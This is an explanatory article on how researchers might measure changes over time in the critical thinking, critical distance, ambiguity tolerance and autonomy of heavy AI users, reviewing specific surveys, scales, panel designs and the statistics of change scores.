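# Measuring Human Judgment and Autonomy over Time in Heavy AI Users

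## What such a study tries to measure, and why one survey is not enough

Researchers who study judgment and autonomy in heavy AI users want to know whether and how people's own thinking changes when they hand much of it to systems such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The suspicion behind this research is that people who rely on AI every day gradually lose, over years, the ability or the inclination to think without it. But AI could also improve their thinking, as a good tutor does, or leave it unchanged. Most of the evidence covers a single moment or a few weeks, which is too short to show a change that takes years. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers need a panel study, which measures the same people in several rounds, called waves.

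### Four capacities

"Thinking for oneself" is too vague to measure. It covers at least four capacities, some better defined than others.

Independent judgment is the ability to reach and defend a sound conclusion without AI help, and to depart from AI advice when it is wrong. The closest established concept is critical thinking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Thinking*, a committee of the American Philosophical Association commissioned a consensus statement on critical thinking for use in education in 1987, and researchers have built standardized tests of critical thinking abilities and dispositions. The statement, as excerpted in Tennessee Tech's *definitions of critical thinking*, describes the ideal thinker as "habitually inquisitive", honest about personal biases and willing to reconsider. Hitchcock (2022), in *Supplement to Critical Thinking*, lists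 independent-mindedness among the dispositions that theorists have proposed, along with respect for legitimate intellectual authority. The latter matters here because taking sound advice from a reliable system is not in itself a failure to think.

Tolerance of ambiguity is how readily a person accepts and works with unclear, incomplete or conflicting information. Psychologists have measured it with questionnaires for decades. An AI that answers every question immediately and confidently might reduce a user's tolerance of ambiguity.

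The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes autonomous agents as self-governing, but philosophers have given many competing answers about what self-government requires, so a study has to pick one. Here, autonomy means acting on reasons and values one endorses. This includes both felt autonomy, which people report, and exercised autonomy, which shows in their choices. The two can differ, since someone who follows every recommendation his assistant makes may still feel entirely free.

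Critical distance is a working name, with no established definition, for holding an AI's output apart from one's own view and examining it before accepting it. The nearest validated construct is "critical thinking in AI use", for which *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) provides a questionnaire. Counting how often people change an AI's output can be misleading as a measure of critical distance, because a student may accept a paragraph after checking it or reword one out of habit. In *What Does It Mean to Use AI Critically?* (2026), Lee and Yu had 44 students at two American universities work on course projects with a chatbot that asked them, after a suggestion, to choose "Accept" or "Adapt" and to write down why. The written reasons drew on eight criteria, including accuracy, fit to the task, practicality and bias. Lee and Yu argue that the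 choice alone gives an incomplete picture of how critically a student engaged.

These capacities also differ in kind, so they need different measures. A skill is what a person can do when trying, so measuring it requires a test with better and worse answers. A disposition is what a person tends to do unprompted, which researchers have to observe over many occasions or, less reliably, ask about. Researchers can do little but ask about a feeling. An accountant might have the skill to find an error in an AI-drafted tax memo when told there is one, but have only a weak disposition to look for errors unprompted, and still feel wrongly sure of noticing anything serious. Heavy AI use could change any one of these without changing the others. Independent judgment is mostly a skill and tolerance of ambiguity is mostly a disposition, while critical distance requires both the ability to examine an output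 and the habit of doing so.

### What a person can do alone

AI makes skill harder to measure because much of what people now produce is joint work, a problem earlier psychology seldom faced. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI and human capability, distinguishes three things an assessor might measure. Individual cognitive capital is the knowledge, transferable skill and judgment that stay with the person, and it is assessed through unassisted performance, retention, transfer to new problems and error detection. Organizational cognitive capital is the shared expertise and routines that survive when staff leave. Human–AI system capability is what people and AI achieve together, including how well the people oversee the AI.

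The joint result can rise while the person's own ability falls. In an invented example, an insurance assessor reviews files into which an examiner has planted 20 errors. In the first year she catches 14 alone and 15 with an AI assistant. A year later, she has had less practice and the company has a better assistant. She now catches 11 alone and 18 with the assistant. If a study recorded only the joint score, she would appear to have improved, when the gain came from the software and her own performance had declined.

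Something similar happened in a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students, described by Riva and colleagues. Unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor improved practice grades by 48%, but once the tutor was removed, the students who had used it did 17% worse on the exam than students who had never had it. Assisted and unassisted performance can also improve together. In a rollout of an AI assistant to 5,172 customer-support agents, which the same review covers, agents kept part of their productivity gain during system outages. Each study should therefore measure the gap between assisted and unassisted performance without assuming its direction in advance.

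### A panel of three people

A numerical example makes most of the remaining terms easier to understand. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each take an unassisted reasoning test once a year, scored from 0 to 100, and record how many hours they use AI each week.

| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 hours, score 80 | 4 hours, score 81 | 6 hours, score 82 |
| Ben | 6 hours, score 70 | 8 hours, score 71 | 10 hours, score 72 |
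| Chloe | 10 hours, score 60 | 12 hours, score 61 | 14 hours, score 62 |

Any single wave would show a perfect negative relation, with people scoring ten points lower for every four more hours of AI they use a week. That is a between-person difference. Within-person change, which is how one person moves around their own usual level, runs the other way in this table. Whenever any of the three uses AI for two more hours a week than the year before, that person scores one point higher. Using a single survey to predict what would happen to Ana's score if she used more AI would therefore get even the direction wrong.

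The scores may have risen because all three people took a similar test three times and got used to it, rather than because of AI. The gap between people doesn't show that AI lowered anyone's score, either. Chloe's job may consist of routine correspondence, which gives her little practice in reasoning, and her employer may provide an AI tool for that work. The job would then be a confounder, something that influences both AI use and the measured capacity and so can create a link between them.

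Selection effects arise when people who use AI, join a study or stay in it differ from people who do not. If Chloe gets bored and leaves after the second wave, the group's average rises from 71 to 77, even though nobody has improved by more than a point.

Ben's judgment is a latent trait, meaning that researchers cannot observe it directly and must infer it from his score on several items or tasks, such as spotting a weak argument or weighing two conflicting reports. Validity is the degree to which the score reflects that trait and not some other one. A test made up of general-knowledge questions could give very consistent results and still be a poor measure of judgment. Reliability is how consistent the results are. If Ben takes two equivalent versions of the test in the same week and gets 71 and 66, a change of one point between years means very little.

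Classical test theory makes this exact. It treats an observed score as a true score plus random error, and defines reliability as the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores. Change is harder to measure than level, because the difference between two waves contains the errors of both. If each wave has reliability r, scores at the two waves correlate at c, the spread of scores is equal at both and the errors are unrelated, then the reliability of the change is (r − c) / (1 − c). A respectable test with r = 0.85 and c = 0.70 gives 0.50. Half of the variation in measured change would be noise, on a test that most researchers would happily use for a single survey. (Whether 71 at the third wave even means the same as 71 at the first is a further matter, which needs formal tests of measurement invariance.)

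### What one survey of 666 people found

*AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) is a good example of how much a single survey can show, since later work on AI and critical thinking often cites it. Michael Gerlich, of SBS Swiss Business School, recruited participants in the United Kingdom through social media, kept 666 valid responses, and interviewed 50 of the participants. The sample was not representative, and 48.5% of respondents held a doctorate.

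The questionnaire had 23 items. The questions on AI use mainly asked how often people used tools such as virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms, and how far they relied on them for decisions. Another set, on cognitive offloading (handing mental work to an outside aid), asked about search engines, smartphones and digital devices. For critical thinking, respondents rated themselves on eight six-point items, such as how often they evaluate their sources and how confident they are that they can tell fake news from legitimate news. Gerlich names the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment as one basis for these items, but that assessment gives people problems to solve, while none of the eight questions has a right answer. The survey therefore measured a reported disposition and a feeling of confidence rather than a skill.

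People who reported more AI use rated their critical thinking lower. The strength of this relationship is unclear, because the article gives the correlation as −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in the next without explaining the difference. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and −1 means a perfect negative one. The −0.49 may belong to a single survey question, because the text also gives −0.494 for the question about evaluating sources. Either value would be a strong association by the standards of survey research.

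In September 2025 the journal published a correction notice, Gerlich (2025). The article's fourth table, on "deep thinking activities" (how often people read, solve puzzles or debate without AI), had duplicated the third, on critical thinking scores. The notice supplies a new fourth table, and Gerlich states that the scientific conclusions are unaffected. But the new table's figures for education and unexplained variation match those in the third table, to rounding, so the same analysis still appears under two different outcomes. The third table is probably the mislabelled one, because these figures fit the spread of answers to the deep-thinking question, which the article also prints. The third table also has no row for AI use, although the article presents it as evidence about AI use. These problems do not affect the correlations, which are the basis for the main claim, but they are a reason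 not to rely on the exact numbers.

If the association is real and roughly as large as reported, it could be because AI use weakens critical thinking. It could equally be because people who already think less critically, or enjoy doing so less, use AI more often. A third factor could also drive both. One possibility is age, since younger respondents used AI more and rated their own critical thinking lower. Another is the wish to appear careful, which might lead the same person to understate their reliance on AI and overstate how much they check sources.

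Gerlich's figures allow a partial check on one such factor, education. It correlates −0.34 with AI use and +0.34 with critical thinking, so it could produce some of the link between them. Controlling for education with the standard partial correlation formula shrinks the correlation between AI use and critical thinking from −0.49 to about −0.42, so education as measured here accounts for only a small part of it. This is a reason to take the association seriously, but it does not establish the direction of the effect or rule out unmeasured factors.

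Such factors can also make AI look better than it is. *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More* (Diliberti, 2026) finds, in American samples of about 1,000 parents and 1,800 teenagers, that higher-income parents use AI more and encourage their teenagers to use it more. Children from richer homes also tend to do better on tests for many reasons. In a survey of those teenagers, family income could therefore make AI look beneficial when it had no effect, or hide a real harm.

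The article's analysis of offloading also cannot establish the direction of causation. Gerlich estimates a total effect of AI use on critical thinking of −0.42, of which −0.25 runs through cognitive offloading. This estimate assumes that AI use leads to offloading, which then weakens critical thinking. But the survey measured all three at one time, and the same correlations would fit if weak critical thinking led people to offload, and offloading led them to AI. Gerlich lists self-report and possible sample bias as limitations, and recommends following people over several years.

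### Belief in harm

If a questionnaire can't show the effect, perhaps people can report it themselves. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) reports on a nationally representative survey of more than 1,000 students aged 12 to 29 by RAND, an American research organization. In December 2025, 67% said that using AI for schoolwork harms critical thinking, up from 54% earlier in the year, according to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026). Over roughly the same months, the share using AI for homework rose from 48% to 62%.

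The survey is a poor measure of actual harm. Among students who do not use AI, 78% believed that it causes this harm, compared with 60% of users. If belief tracked harm, AI would be doing more harm to students who do not use it. A more natural reading is that worry keeps some students from using AI. *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills* (Prothero, 2026) reports a consistent pattern, in which students who used AI more for schoolwork were more likely to be unworried and to attend a school that permits it. Belief is therefore partly a cause of exposure (the amount and kind of AI use under study), so a panel should record it.

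People may also be thinking of others when they answer. *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026), the first wave of a panel survey of undergraduates, found that 92% agreed that AI is harmful to writing, and that students reported far more misuse by their peers than by themselves. Such a belief can spread through news and conversation even if no one's ability has changed, though it can also be true. Heather Schwartz, who worked on the RAND survey, told Prothero that thinking AI harms one's critical thinking is not proof that it does, but that a handful of studies do show AI working as a crutch.

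### The causal question

A study of heavy users should find out how a person's later capacity would differ if they had used AI less, or differently. Let Y(a) be the score a person would get on an unassisted test at some later date after following a pattern of AI use a, and let Y(b) be the score the same person would get on the same date after following pattern b. The effect of a compared with b is Y(a) − Y(b). Each person follows only one pattern, so one of the two scores is always missing, however much data researchers collect on that person. At best, researchers can estimate the average difference across many people, by finding other people whose scores can fairly stand in for the missing ones.

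Chloe's case shows why a study has to compare her score with what it would have been without the extra AI use, rather than with her starting score. She went from 10 hours a week to 14, and her score rose from 60 to 62. If she would have reached 65 at 10 hours through familiarity with the test, the extra use lowered her score by three points. If she would have stayed at 60, it raised her score by two. Her own record is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which is true.

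A study from China comes closer to answering this question than a one-off survey can. *When AI Does the Homework, Students Lose the Skills That Matter Most* (Schwartz, 2026) summarizes a working paper by David Strömberg, Victor Lei and Yanhui Wu, who analysed 30 months of data on more than 26,000 students in grades 7 to 12. They compared students who reported first using AI at different times, and estimated that AI use cut homework time, raised homework grades, and lowered closed-book exam scores by about 20% compared with previous average scores. In this kind of design, students who have not yet started using AI help show how those who have would have done without it. The comparison relies on the timing of adoption being unrelated to how students were already developing, so it works badly if students turn to AI just as they begin to struggle or lose interest.

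The question includes the words "or differently" because hours are a crude measure of how people use AI. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) interprets the conflicting literature, including Gerlich's survey, as a sign that exposure matters less than how people organize their reliance on the tool and evaluate its output. The high-school experiment with the GPT-4 tutor also suggests this. A second version of the tutor, which gave hints instead of solutions, largely prevented the loss on the exam seen with the unrestricted version. A panel that recorded only time spent with AI would not have distinguished between the two groups of students.

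## Critical distance: the Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale

Hours of use do not show how people treat an AI's output, so a panel study also needs to measure critical distance at every wave. The most developed candidate is the Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale, a 13-item questionnaire that Gabriel Lau, of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and five colleagues present in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*. They treat critical thinking in AI use as a disposition with three parts: checking what an AI produces, finding out how the models work and where they fail, and thinking about the wider consequences of relying on them. The first of their six studies produced the items, and 1,341 people answered them in the other five.

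### Writing and screening the items

Lau and colleagues began with 90 statements, 18 for each of five proposed dimensions: verification, scepticism, openness, motivation to understand AI, and ethical reflection. They adapted most of the statements from questionnaires on general critical thinking. For example, they changed a statement about checking a source's credibility before making a judgment into one about checking the sources of AI-generated information before relying on it. Three senior members of the team cut the 90 statements to 30. A total of 24 students and recent graduates in Singapore then sorted these into the five dimensions over four rounds, and the team reworded statements that too many participants misplaced. The number of statements that failed the threshold for agreement fell from 16 in the first round to three in the last, and the team dropped those three, leaving 27.

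In the second study, 270 American adults rated the 27 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The team used exploratory factor analysis to find groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together across people. The analysis yielded three usable groups instead of five, and the team kept the 13 statements that fitted them well. Five are about verification, for example often looking at the sources of AI content before relying on it. Four are about motivation, for example trying to understand why an AI gives different answers. Four are about reflection, for example sometimes thinking about how AI use affects the environment. The total score is the average of the three group averages.

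This screening moved the scale some way from critical distance. Scepticism and openness disappeared as dimensions, and the discarded statements included one about trusting one's own judgment more than AI suggestions and one about wondering whether AI responses are biased. The team had reasonable grounds for its cuts (a statement about staying sceptical, for example, belonged to more than one group), but none of the 13 items covers the part of critical distance that involves keeping an output separate from one's own view. The reflection items cover concern about AI's effects on society. Since each facet counts for a third of the total, a person who moves from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" on the environment item alone gains a third of a point without checking any more answers. A panel should therefore report the verification facet separately.

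The third and fourth studies, with 376 and 290 American adults, confirmed the three-facet structure. In the third, scores correlated .70 with a questionnaire on the general disposition to think critically, but some of this overlap is built in because many of the scale's original statements drew on that questionnaire. Scores were not reliably related to performance on a four-question test of cognitive reflection, which uses puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Lau and colleagues point out that many online participants have seen such puzzles before, so this is weak evidence against the scale. But it suggests that a high score should not be taken as a sign of general reasoning ability.

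The table below shows the main results by facet. The accuracy column comes from the sixth study's fact-checking task and shows how many percentage points accuracy differed for each additional point on the scale.

| | Correlation with frequency of AI use | Accuracy per scale point | Retest after one week | Retest after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | .23 | 6.56 | .75 | .66 |
| Motivation | .26 | 3.76 | .63 | .63 |
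| Reflection | .08 (not reliable) | 2.80 (not reliable) | .70 | .61 |
| Total | .26 | 6.91 | .70 | .65 |

### The fact-checking task

A questionnaire about checking is more believable if high scorers also do better when they have something to check. In the sixth study, 191 online participants from the United States and elsewhere filled in the scale and then worked through 12 statements, six true and six false, in a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Half of the statements came with a link to a relevant page, and the others had no link, a broken link, or a link to an unhelpful page. Participants marked each statement correct, incorrect or unsure.

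People who scored one point higher on the scale got 6.91 percentage points more of the answers right, which is less than one statement in 12. The scale accounted for 6% of the variance in accuracy, equivalent to a correlation of about .25. Assuming normally distributed scores, if we picked two participants at random, the one with the higher scale score would also be more accurate about 58% of the time.

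This is modest, but many self-ratings do worse. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), a review of measures of competent AI use, pooled three studies that compared people's ratings of their own AI literacy with their scores on an AI literacy test. The pooled correlation was .055 (95% interval −.047 to .156). All three studies came from one research program and concerned knowledge about AI rather than checking, so they are only roughly comparable with Lau's scale. Verí counts the fact-checking result as a strength of the scale but still recommends adding a short verification task where actual performance matters.

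It is less clear that high scorers did better because they checked more. The verification facet alone predicted accuracy slightly better than the total score did, and it also predicted accuracy on statements with a relevant link, as expected if careful people opened and used the link. But the advantage associated with a higher total score was largest where the chatbot offered no usable evidence (10.32 points per scale point) and was not reliably different from zero where it did (3.51 points). Lau and colleagues infer that high scorers looked for evidence elsewhere. Some may have, although participants were told that they needed no other tools. Some may also have known the answers already, since the fixed list included popular trivia, such as the claim that honey never spoils. Ten participants wrote that they had relied on their own knowledge, and the study did not measure what people knew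 beforehand.

The scoring is also a problem because it counted "unsure" as a wrong answer. Suppose two people each know six of the 12 answers and have no idea about the rest. One marks the other six as unsure and scores 50%. The other guesses and scores 75% on average. The task therefore rewards people for committing to an answer, even though a person with good critical distance might well choose "unsure". A panel could avoid this by scoring wrong answers and "unsure" separately. It could also give some participants the same statements without a chatbot, to see how much of the accuracy is related to AI.

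### Why frequent users score higher

In the fourth study, people who used AI more often scored higher on the scale, with a correlation of .26. Gerlich found that more frequent users scored lower, but on ratings of critical thinking in general. All of the participants in Lau's study used AI, and 92% used it at least a few times a week, so the result concerns differences among fairly regular users.

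Using AI every day may make people more critical of it, because they see it fail more often and learn where it tends to make mistakes. If so, their scores should rise after they start using AI heavily, which no single survey can show. The indirect evidence for this is weak. Akgun and Toker surveyed 891 students in the United States and Türkiye for *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* and found that familiarity with AI correlated only .12 with whether students said they had thought critically about its output on an academic task. Familiarity also had no direct link to critical thinking once Akgun and Toker accounted for how students divided work with the tool and whether they reworked its output. So experience may help people who use AI actively, but more use alone does not seem to be enough. Causation could also run the other way, if people who check carefully get more value out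 of AI and therefore use it more.

Keen users may also describe themselves too favourably. Lau and colleagues tested one form of this with a standard questionnaire on social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, and found a correlation of only .01 with their scale. Liking AI doesn't explain the scores either, since positive attitudes to AI had a weak negative correlation with them in the third study and no reliable one in the fourth. But users can answer honestly and still be wrong about how critically they think, because they usually never find out about the errors they miss. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,503 Americans by researchers at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, about 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they did so at least some of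 the time. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of university students endorsed verifying AI output, but fewer said they had become better at evaluating its accuracy.

In the fourth study, scores correlated .28 with emotional attachment to AI, about as strongly as with frequency of use, which is surprising for a measure of critical distance. One explanation is that agreement raises the score on all 13 items, so people who tend to agree with any statement will score higher on both this scale and the attachment scale.

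Familiarity with AI may also raise scores on the items. Frequency of use is related to motivation and verification but hardly at all to reflection, which offers some support for this. A person who seldom opens a chatbot has few occasions to wonder why it gives different answers, or to check its content "often", but can worry about its effects on society as easily as anyone else. This seems the most natural explanation of the pattern, although improvement through practice would produce a similar one. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what share of outputs each person checks and how many planted errors each person catches. Lau and colleagues report no measure of AI use for participants in the fact-checking study, so we can't tell whether frequent users were also more accurate. Without such evidence, the correlation of .26 gives little reason to think that heavy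 use improves critical distance.

### Interviews as a check on self-reports

A newer questionnaire, the Generative AI Reliance Types Scale, has a similar problem, although its developers went further in asking people what their answers meant. Hossain and Nawmi (2026) present the scale in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, and 382 undergraduates at an American public university completed it. Its 20 items cover four kinds of reliance. Strategic reliance means planning one's use of AI and critically evaluating its output. Instrumental reliance means delegating limited tasks, such as rephrasing a sentence. Dependent reliance means accepting output by default, and dialogic reliance means working out ideas in a back-and-forth with the AI.

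The most useful finding for a panel study is the near-zero correlation (−.09) between critical evaluation and dependent reliance. Students who verified facts were only slightly less likely to accept output by default. If the figure is right, a person could keep checking facts while becoming more dependent in other ways, and a study that measured only verification would miss the change. However, the tendency to agree with statements raises both scores together, so it could be hiding a stronger negative relation.

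Hossain and Nawmi call their validation "multi-source", but the other sources are interviews with 14 of the students and further self-reports, with no usage logs or performance test. Seven students described dependent use, but all said it was in the past. They may have changed, or they may have been reluctant to admit to a current habit, in which case the questionnaire would underestimate dependence too. Another student had cut down on AI after a disputed accusation of cheating, which the scale could record as deliberate, strategic restraint. The interviews are also not an independent check, because the interviewers told students which type the survey had assigned to them and asked whether it fitted.

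Strategic reliance correlated .55 with earlier exposure to AI, but this isn't necessarily stronger evidence that experienced users are more careful. Half of the strategic items are about planning, such as setting objectives for AI before each writing session. A student who hardly uses AI can't truthfully agree with those items, however critical he is of what it produces.

### Can the scale detect change?

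The Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale may be poor at detecting change in a person, even if it is good at distinguishing between people. Lau and colleagues chose the items by how answers differed between people on one occasion. The items have no time frame, and several contain the word "sometimes", so a user who used to check every answer and now checks one in fifty can still agree that she sometimes consults other sources. A user who already strongly agrees with the items cannot score higher if her checking improves. None of the six studies directly tested whether the scale detects change by giving it before and after training known to improve checking.

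Lau and colleagues did test the scale's stability. Ninety-two university students in Singapore took it twice, one week apart, and their scores correlated .70. A separate group of 122 people in Singapore took it twice, two weeks apart, and their scores correlated .65. The difference is well within the margin of error. Lau and colleagues conclude that the scale is suitable for following people over time, but this is true only for some purposes.

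How far it is true depends on the reliability of a change score, meaning the share of the variation in measured change that reflects true change. Let r11 and r22 be the reliabilities at two waves, and r12 the correlation between the scores at those waves. If scores vary equally at both waves, and we set that variance to 1, the variance of the difference between them is 2 − 2r12. True scores make up r11 and r22 of the variance at the two waves, and random errors contribute nothing to the correlation between waves, so the variance of true change is r11 + r22 − 2r12. This gives:

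reliability of change = (r11 + r22 − 2r12) / (2 − 2r12)

When both waves are equally reliable, this simplifies to the formula given earlier, which yielded 0.50 for reliabilities of .85 and a correlation of .70 between waves.

The reliability of change depends heavily on which reliability estimate goes into the formula. The 13 items had an internal consistency of .88 in the third study. If yearly waves correlate at .70, using that figure for both waves gives a reliability of change of .60. But a bad mood or a recent news story about AI errors can shift many answers at once, and internal consistency treats that shift as part of the true score. The retest correlation is therefore the better guide for lasting changes. With a retest reliability of .70 and the same yearly correlation, the formula gives zero, because people would have moved relative to each other no more in a year than in a week.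 If the yearly correlation fell to .50, the reliability of change would be .40.

For one person, the uncertainty is large. The standard error of a single score is the standard deviation times √(1 − reliability), or about 0.55 standard deviations at a reliability of .70. A difference between two scores includes the error in both, so its standard error is √2 times as large, about 0.77. For 95% confidence that a change is more than noise, the change must be at least 1.96 times that, or roughly 1.5 standard deviations. Someone who started in the middle of the distribution would have to rise above about 94% of people before a researcher could be that confident she had changed. Except in extreme cases, the scale therefore can't show whether AI has weakened or sharpened an individual's critical distance. Other scales share this problem with Lau's. An earlier review of 16 AI literacy scales, which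 Verí summarizes, found that measurement error had not been examined for any of them.

Group averages are far more precise than individual scores, because random errors in different people's scores largely cancel out. Suppose 400 heavy users take the scale a year apart and their two scores correlate .50. Their change scores would have the same standard deviation as the scale itself, so the standard error of the average change would be 1/√400, or 0.05 standard deviations. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting an average change of 0.14 standard deviations, less than a tenth of what a single person would need to show. Detecting a difference in average change between 400 heavy users and 400 lighter users with the same probability would require a difference of about 0.20 standard deviations. A study can detect an average change even when the reliability of change is low. If everyone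 declined by the same amount, that reliability would be zero, because people would not differ in true change, but the average decline would still be easy to detect.

A large sample does not protect against errors that all participants share. If schools and employers spend a year telling people that responsible users check their sources, participants may all rate themselves higher without checking more, and a sample of 10,000 would only make the false improvement look more certain. The items could also change meaning as AI improves. A panel can guard against these problems by having participants look for planted errors in AI output each time they complete the scale. If their ratings rose but they caught no more errors, researchers would have good reason not to treat the higher ratings as better judgment.

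## Tolerance of ambiguity and autonomy: what the older questionnaires capture

The Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale dates only from 2025, so it has no long record of repeated use. The questionnaires on tolerance of ambiguity and autonomy are much older. Psychologists have given some of the ambiguity questionnaires to the same people, mostly medical students, years apart. A panel of AI users would face the same problems as those studies.

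### From prejudice to a 13-item scale

Else Frenkel-Brunswik introduced intolerance of ambiguity as a personality trait in 1948, in work on prejudice. *Ambiguity tolerance in organizations* (2015), which draws on a 2013 review of the field by Furnham and Marks, quotes her description of people with "a tendency to resort to black white solutions" who accept or reject others wholesale. Much of what she described was observable behaviour. According to *Preliminary Validation of the Spanish Version of the Multiple Stimulus Types Ambiguity* (Arquero and McLain, 2010), this included settling too early on one solution to an unclear problem and then being reluctant to change it.

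In 1962 Stanley Budner narrowed the idea to a tendency to see ambiguous situations as threatening, and wrote a questionnaire to measure it. He divided ambiguous situations into new, complex and contradictory ones. UBC Sauder's *Intolerance of Ambiguity Scale* describes his 16 items, which people rate from 1 to 7. One item is the statement that an expert who gives no definite answer probably doesn't know much.

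Researchers used Budner's scale widely, although its 16 items are only weakly related to one another. In his own work, the scale's internal consistency (alpha, which normally runs from 0 to 1) was .49, which implies an average correlation between items of only about .06.

David McLain designed the Multiple Stimulus Types Ambiguity Tolerance Scale to address this problem. The current version, the MSTAT-II, has 13 items, and Arquero and McLain report an alpha of about .82 for both the English original and a Spanish translation tested on 1,449 students. People rate how far they agree with statements such as that they prefer familiar situations to new ones, or that they avoid problems with no clearly best solution. McLain left out items about specific situations, which is an advantage in a panel study. Someone who has spent three years getting instant answers from a chatbot might well change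 her response to Budner's item about the expert without becoming less tolerant of ambiguity in general.

The higher alpha comes partly from repetition, though. Six of the 13 items contain the word "ambiguous" or "ambiguity", and three of those are essentially statements that one tolerates ambiguous situations badly, tolerates them well or dislikes them. Near-duplicates raise internal consistency without covering more of the trait. Respondents also have to decide for themselves what counts as ambiguous.

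### One trait or several

McLain's analyses support treating tolerance of ambiguity as a single general trait, but *Tolerance of ambiguity as a content specific construct* concludes that it depends on what the ambiguity is about, so a person might accept ambiguity in one area of life and not in another. Marco Lauriola and colleagues found three dimensions in the existing questionnaires, which UBC Sauder's *Multidimensional Attitude towards Ambiguity Scale (MAAS)* lists as moral absolutism, discomfort with ambiguity, and need for complexity and novelty. The item given for moral absolutism divides people into the weak and the strong, and using a chatbot for spreadsheets seems unlikely to change anyone's answer to it.

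The best evidence against a single trait comes from *Tolerance for uncertainty and medical students' specialty choices* (Wegwarth, Pfoch and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave three established measures to 563 final-year medical students in Germany. One was a four-item descendant of Budner's scale, one measured stress from uncertainty in patient care, and one measured how worried students would be by uncertain diagnoses in short scenarios. The measures correlated only .21 to .56 with each other.

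Random error makes such correlations look weaker than they are. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Even after this correction, and with one faulty item removed from the Budner scale, the correlations are only about .39, .42 and .67. If all three scales measured the same trait, the corrected correlations would be close to 1.

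The faulty item measured whether students would prefer the clear work of a surgeon or radiologist to the uncertainties of a psychiatrist. With it included, future surgeons appeared to tolerate less uncertainty, and intended specialty accounted for about 8% of the variation in scores. That figure fell to 0.3% without the item, which had simply measured which specialty students liked. A researcher who wrote an item about preferring a chatbot's clear answer over an open question would create a link between AI use and intolerance of ambiguity in the same way.

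### Ambiguity aversion and need for closure

Economists mean something narrower by aversion to ambiguity, and they measure it through choices. The standard example comes from Daniel Ellsberg's work in 1961. A player chooses one of two urns and wins $100 if she draws a red ball from it. The first urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The second also holds 100 red and black balls, but she doesn't know how many of each. Many people choose the first urn, and they choose it again when the prize is for drawing black.

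No belief about the second urn can justify both choices. Suppose she assigns probability p to drawing red from the second urn. Preferring the first urn for red implies that p is below 0.5. Preferring it for black implies that 1 − p is below 0.5, so p must also be above 0.5. Her choices must therefore reflect a dislike of missing information.

The strength of this dislike can be measured. Suppose she finds a bet on red from the second urn exactly as good as a bet on red from an urn known to hold 42 red balls in 100, and her figure for black is also 42. The two figures add up to 84 instead of 100, and the missing 16 points measure her ambiguity aversion.

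This differs from low tolerance of ambiguity on McLain's scale. A retired engineer might love ambiguous problems and still choose the first urn every time, because he gives up nothing by doing so. Need for closure, the wish to settle a question with a definite answer, differs from both. Suppose the organizer will draw the ball in a week. The first urn involves no ambiguity, since the chance of red is exactly one half, but a person with a strong need for closure would dislike the wait equally with either urn and might pay to have the draw today.

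Heavy AI use could change one of these without changing the others. Because a chatbot can settle almost any question within seconds, heavy users would most plausibly develop a stronger need for closure and become less willing to leave a question open overnight. Their choices between urns might not change. If a panel study used only one of these measures, researchers could miss a real change or wrongly report it as a change in all three.

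### Medical students as a test case

Medical students are a useful test of whether tolerance of ambiguity changes, because they face unclear symptoms and conflicting evidence for years during their training. In *Measuring the ambiguity tolerance of medical students*, Weissenstein, Ligges and colleagues (2014) compared 622 German students in different years of the course, and later researchers cite their study as finding no relation between tolerance and level of training. This kind of comparison can't settle whether tolerance changes, because the students in each year are different people. Geller, Faden and Levine (1990), in *Tolerance for ambiguity among medical students*, suggested that whom a school admits may matter more for tolerance than how it trains them.

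Han, Schupack and colleagues (2015), in *Temporal changes in tolerance of uncertainty among medical students*, did follow individuals. At one American medical school, 26 students completed three scales at the end of their first year and again at the end of their fourth. General tolerance of ambiguity did not reliably change, and neither did attitude to risk. Aversion to conflicting medical evidence fell from 3.05 to 2.65 on a six-point scale, so students became more tolerant of it. (The article's abstract gives the opposite direction, apparently because higher scores on this scale mean lower tolerance.)

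Han and colleagues suggest that training in evidence-based medicine taught students to expect experts to disagree. If so, the students may have learned a fact about medicine without changing in temperament, which would explain why their scores on the general scale hardly changed. With 26 people, however, the study could easily have missed a moderate change on the other scales. A parallel study of AI users would ask about ambiguity in the work they give to AI as well as about ambiguity in general.

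By contrast, tolerance fell in a Canadian study, *The erosion of ambiguity tolerance and sustainment of perfectionism in undergraduate medical training* (2020). Ndoja, Chahine and colleagues surveyed a class of 174 medical students near the start and end of their first year of clinical work, using a 29-item scale about ambiguity in medicine. The average score dropped from 59.5 to 43.9, nearly two standard deviations. The researchers suggest that moving to a new department every few weeks kept students anxious.

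A fall of this size is hard to believe. *Family physicians have greater ambiguity tolerance in the clinical context* used the Japanese version of the scale and found that family physicians scored only about six to seven points higher than other doctors before adjustment. If the two versions use the same scoring, these students' scores fell by more than twice that difference in a year.

Only 51 students answered the first survey and 62 the second, and their anonymous replies could not be matched. Some of the drop could therefore come from different people answering. Ndoja and colleagues say the two groups overlapped substantially, but they could not directly check how much. A change in scoring between the surveys could also produce such a drop. With a code linking each student's two replies, they could at least have ruled out the first explanation.

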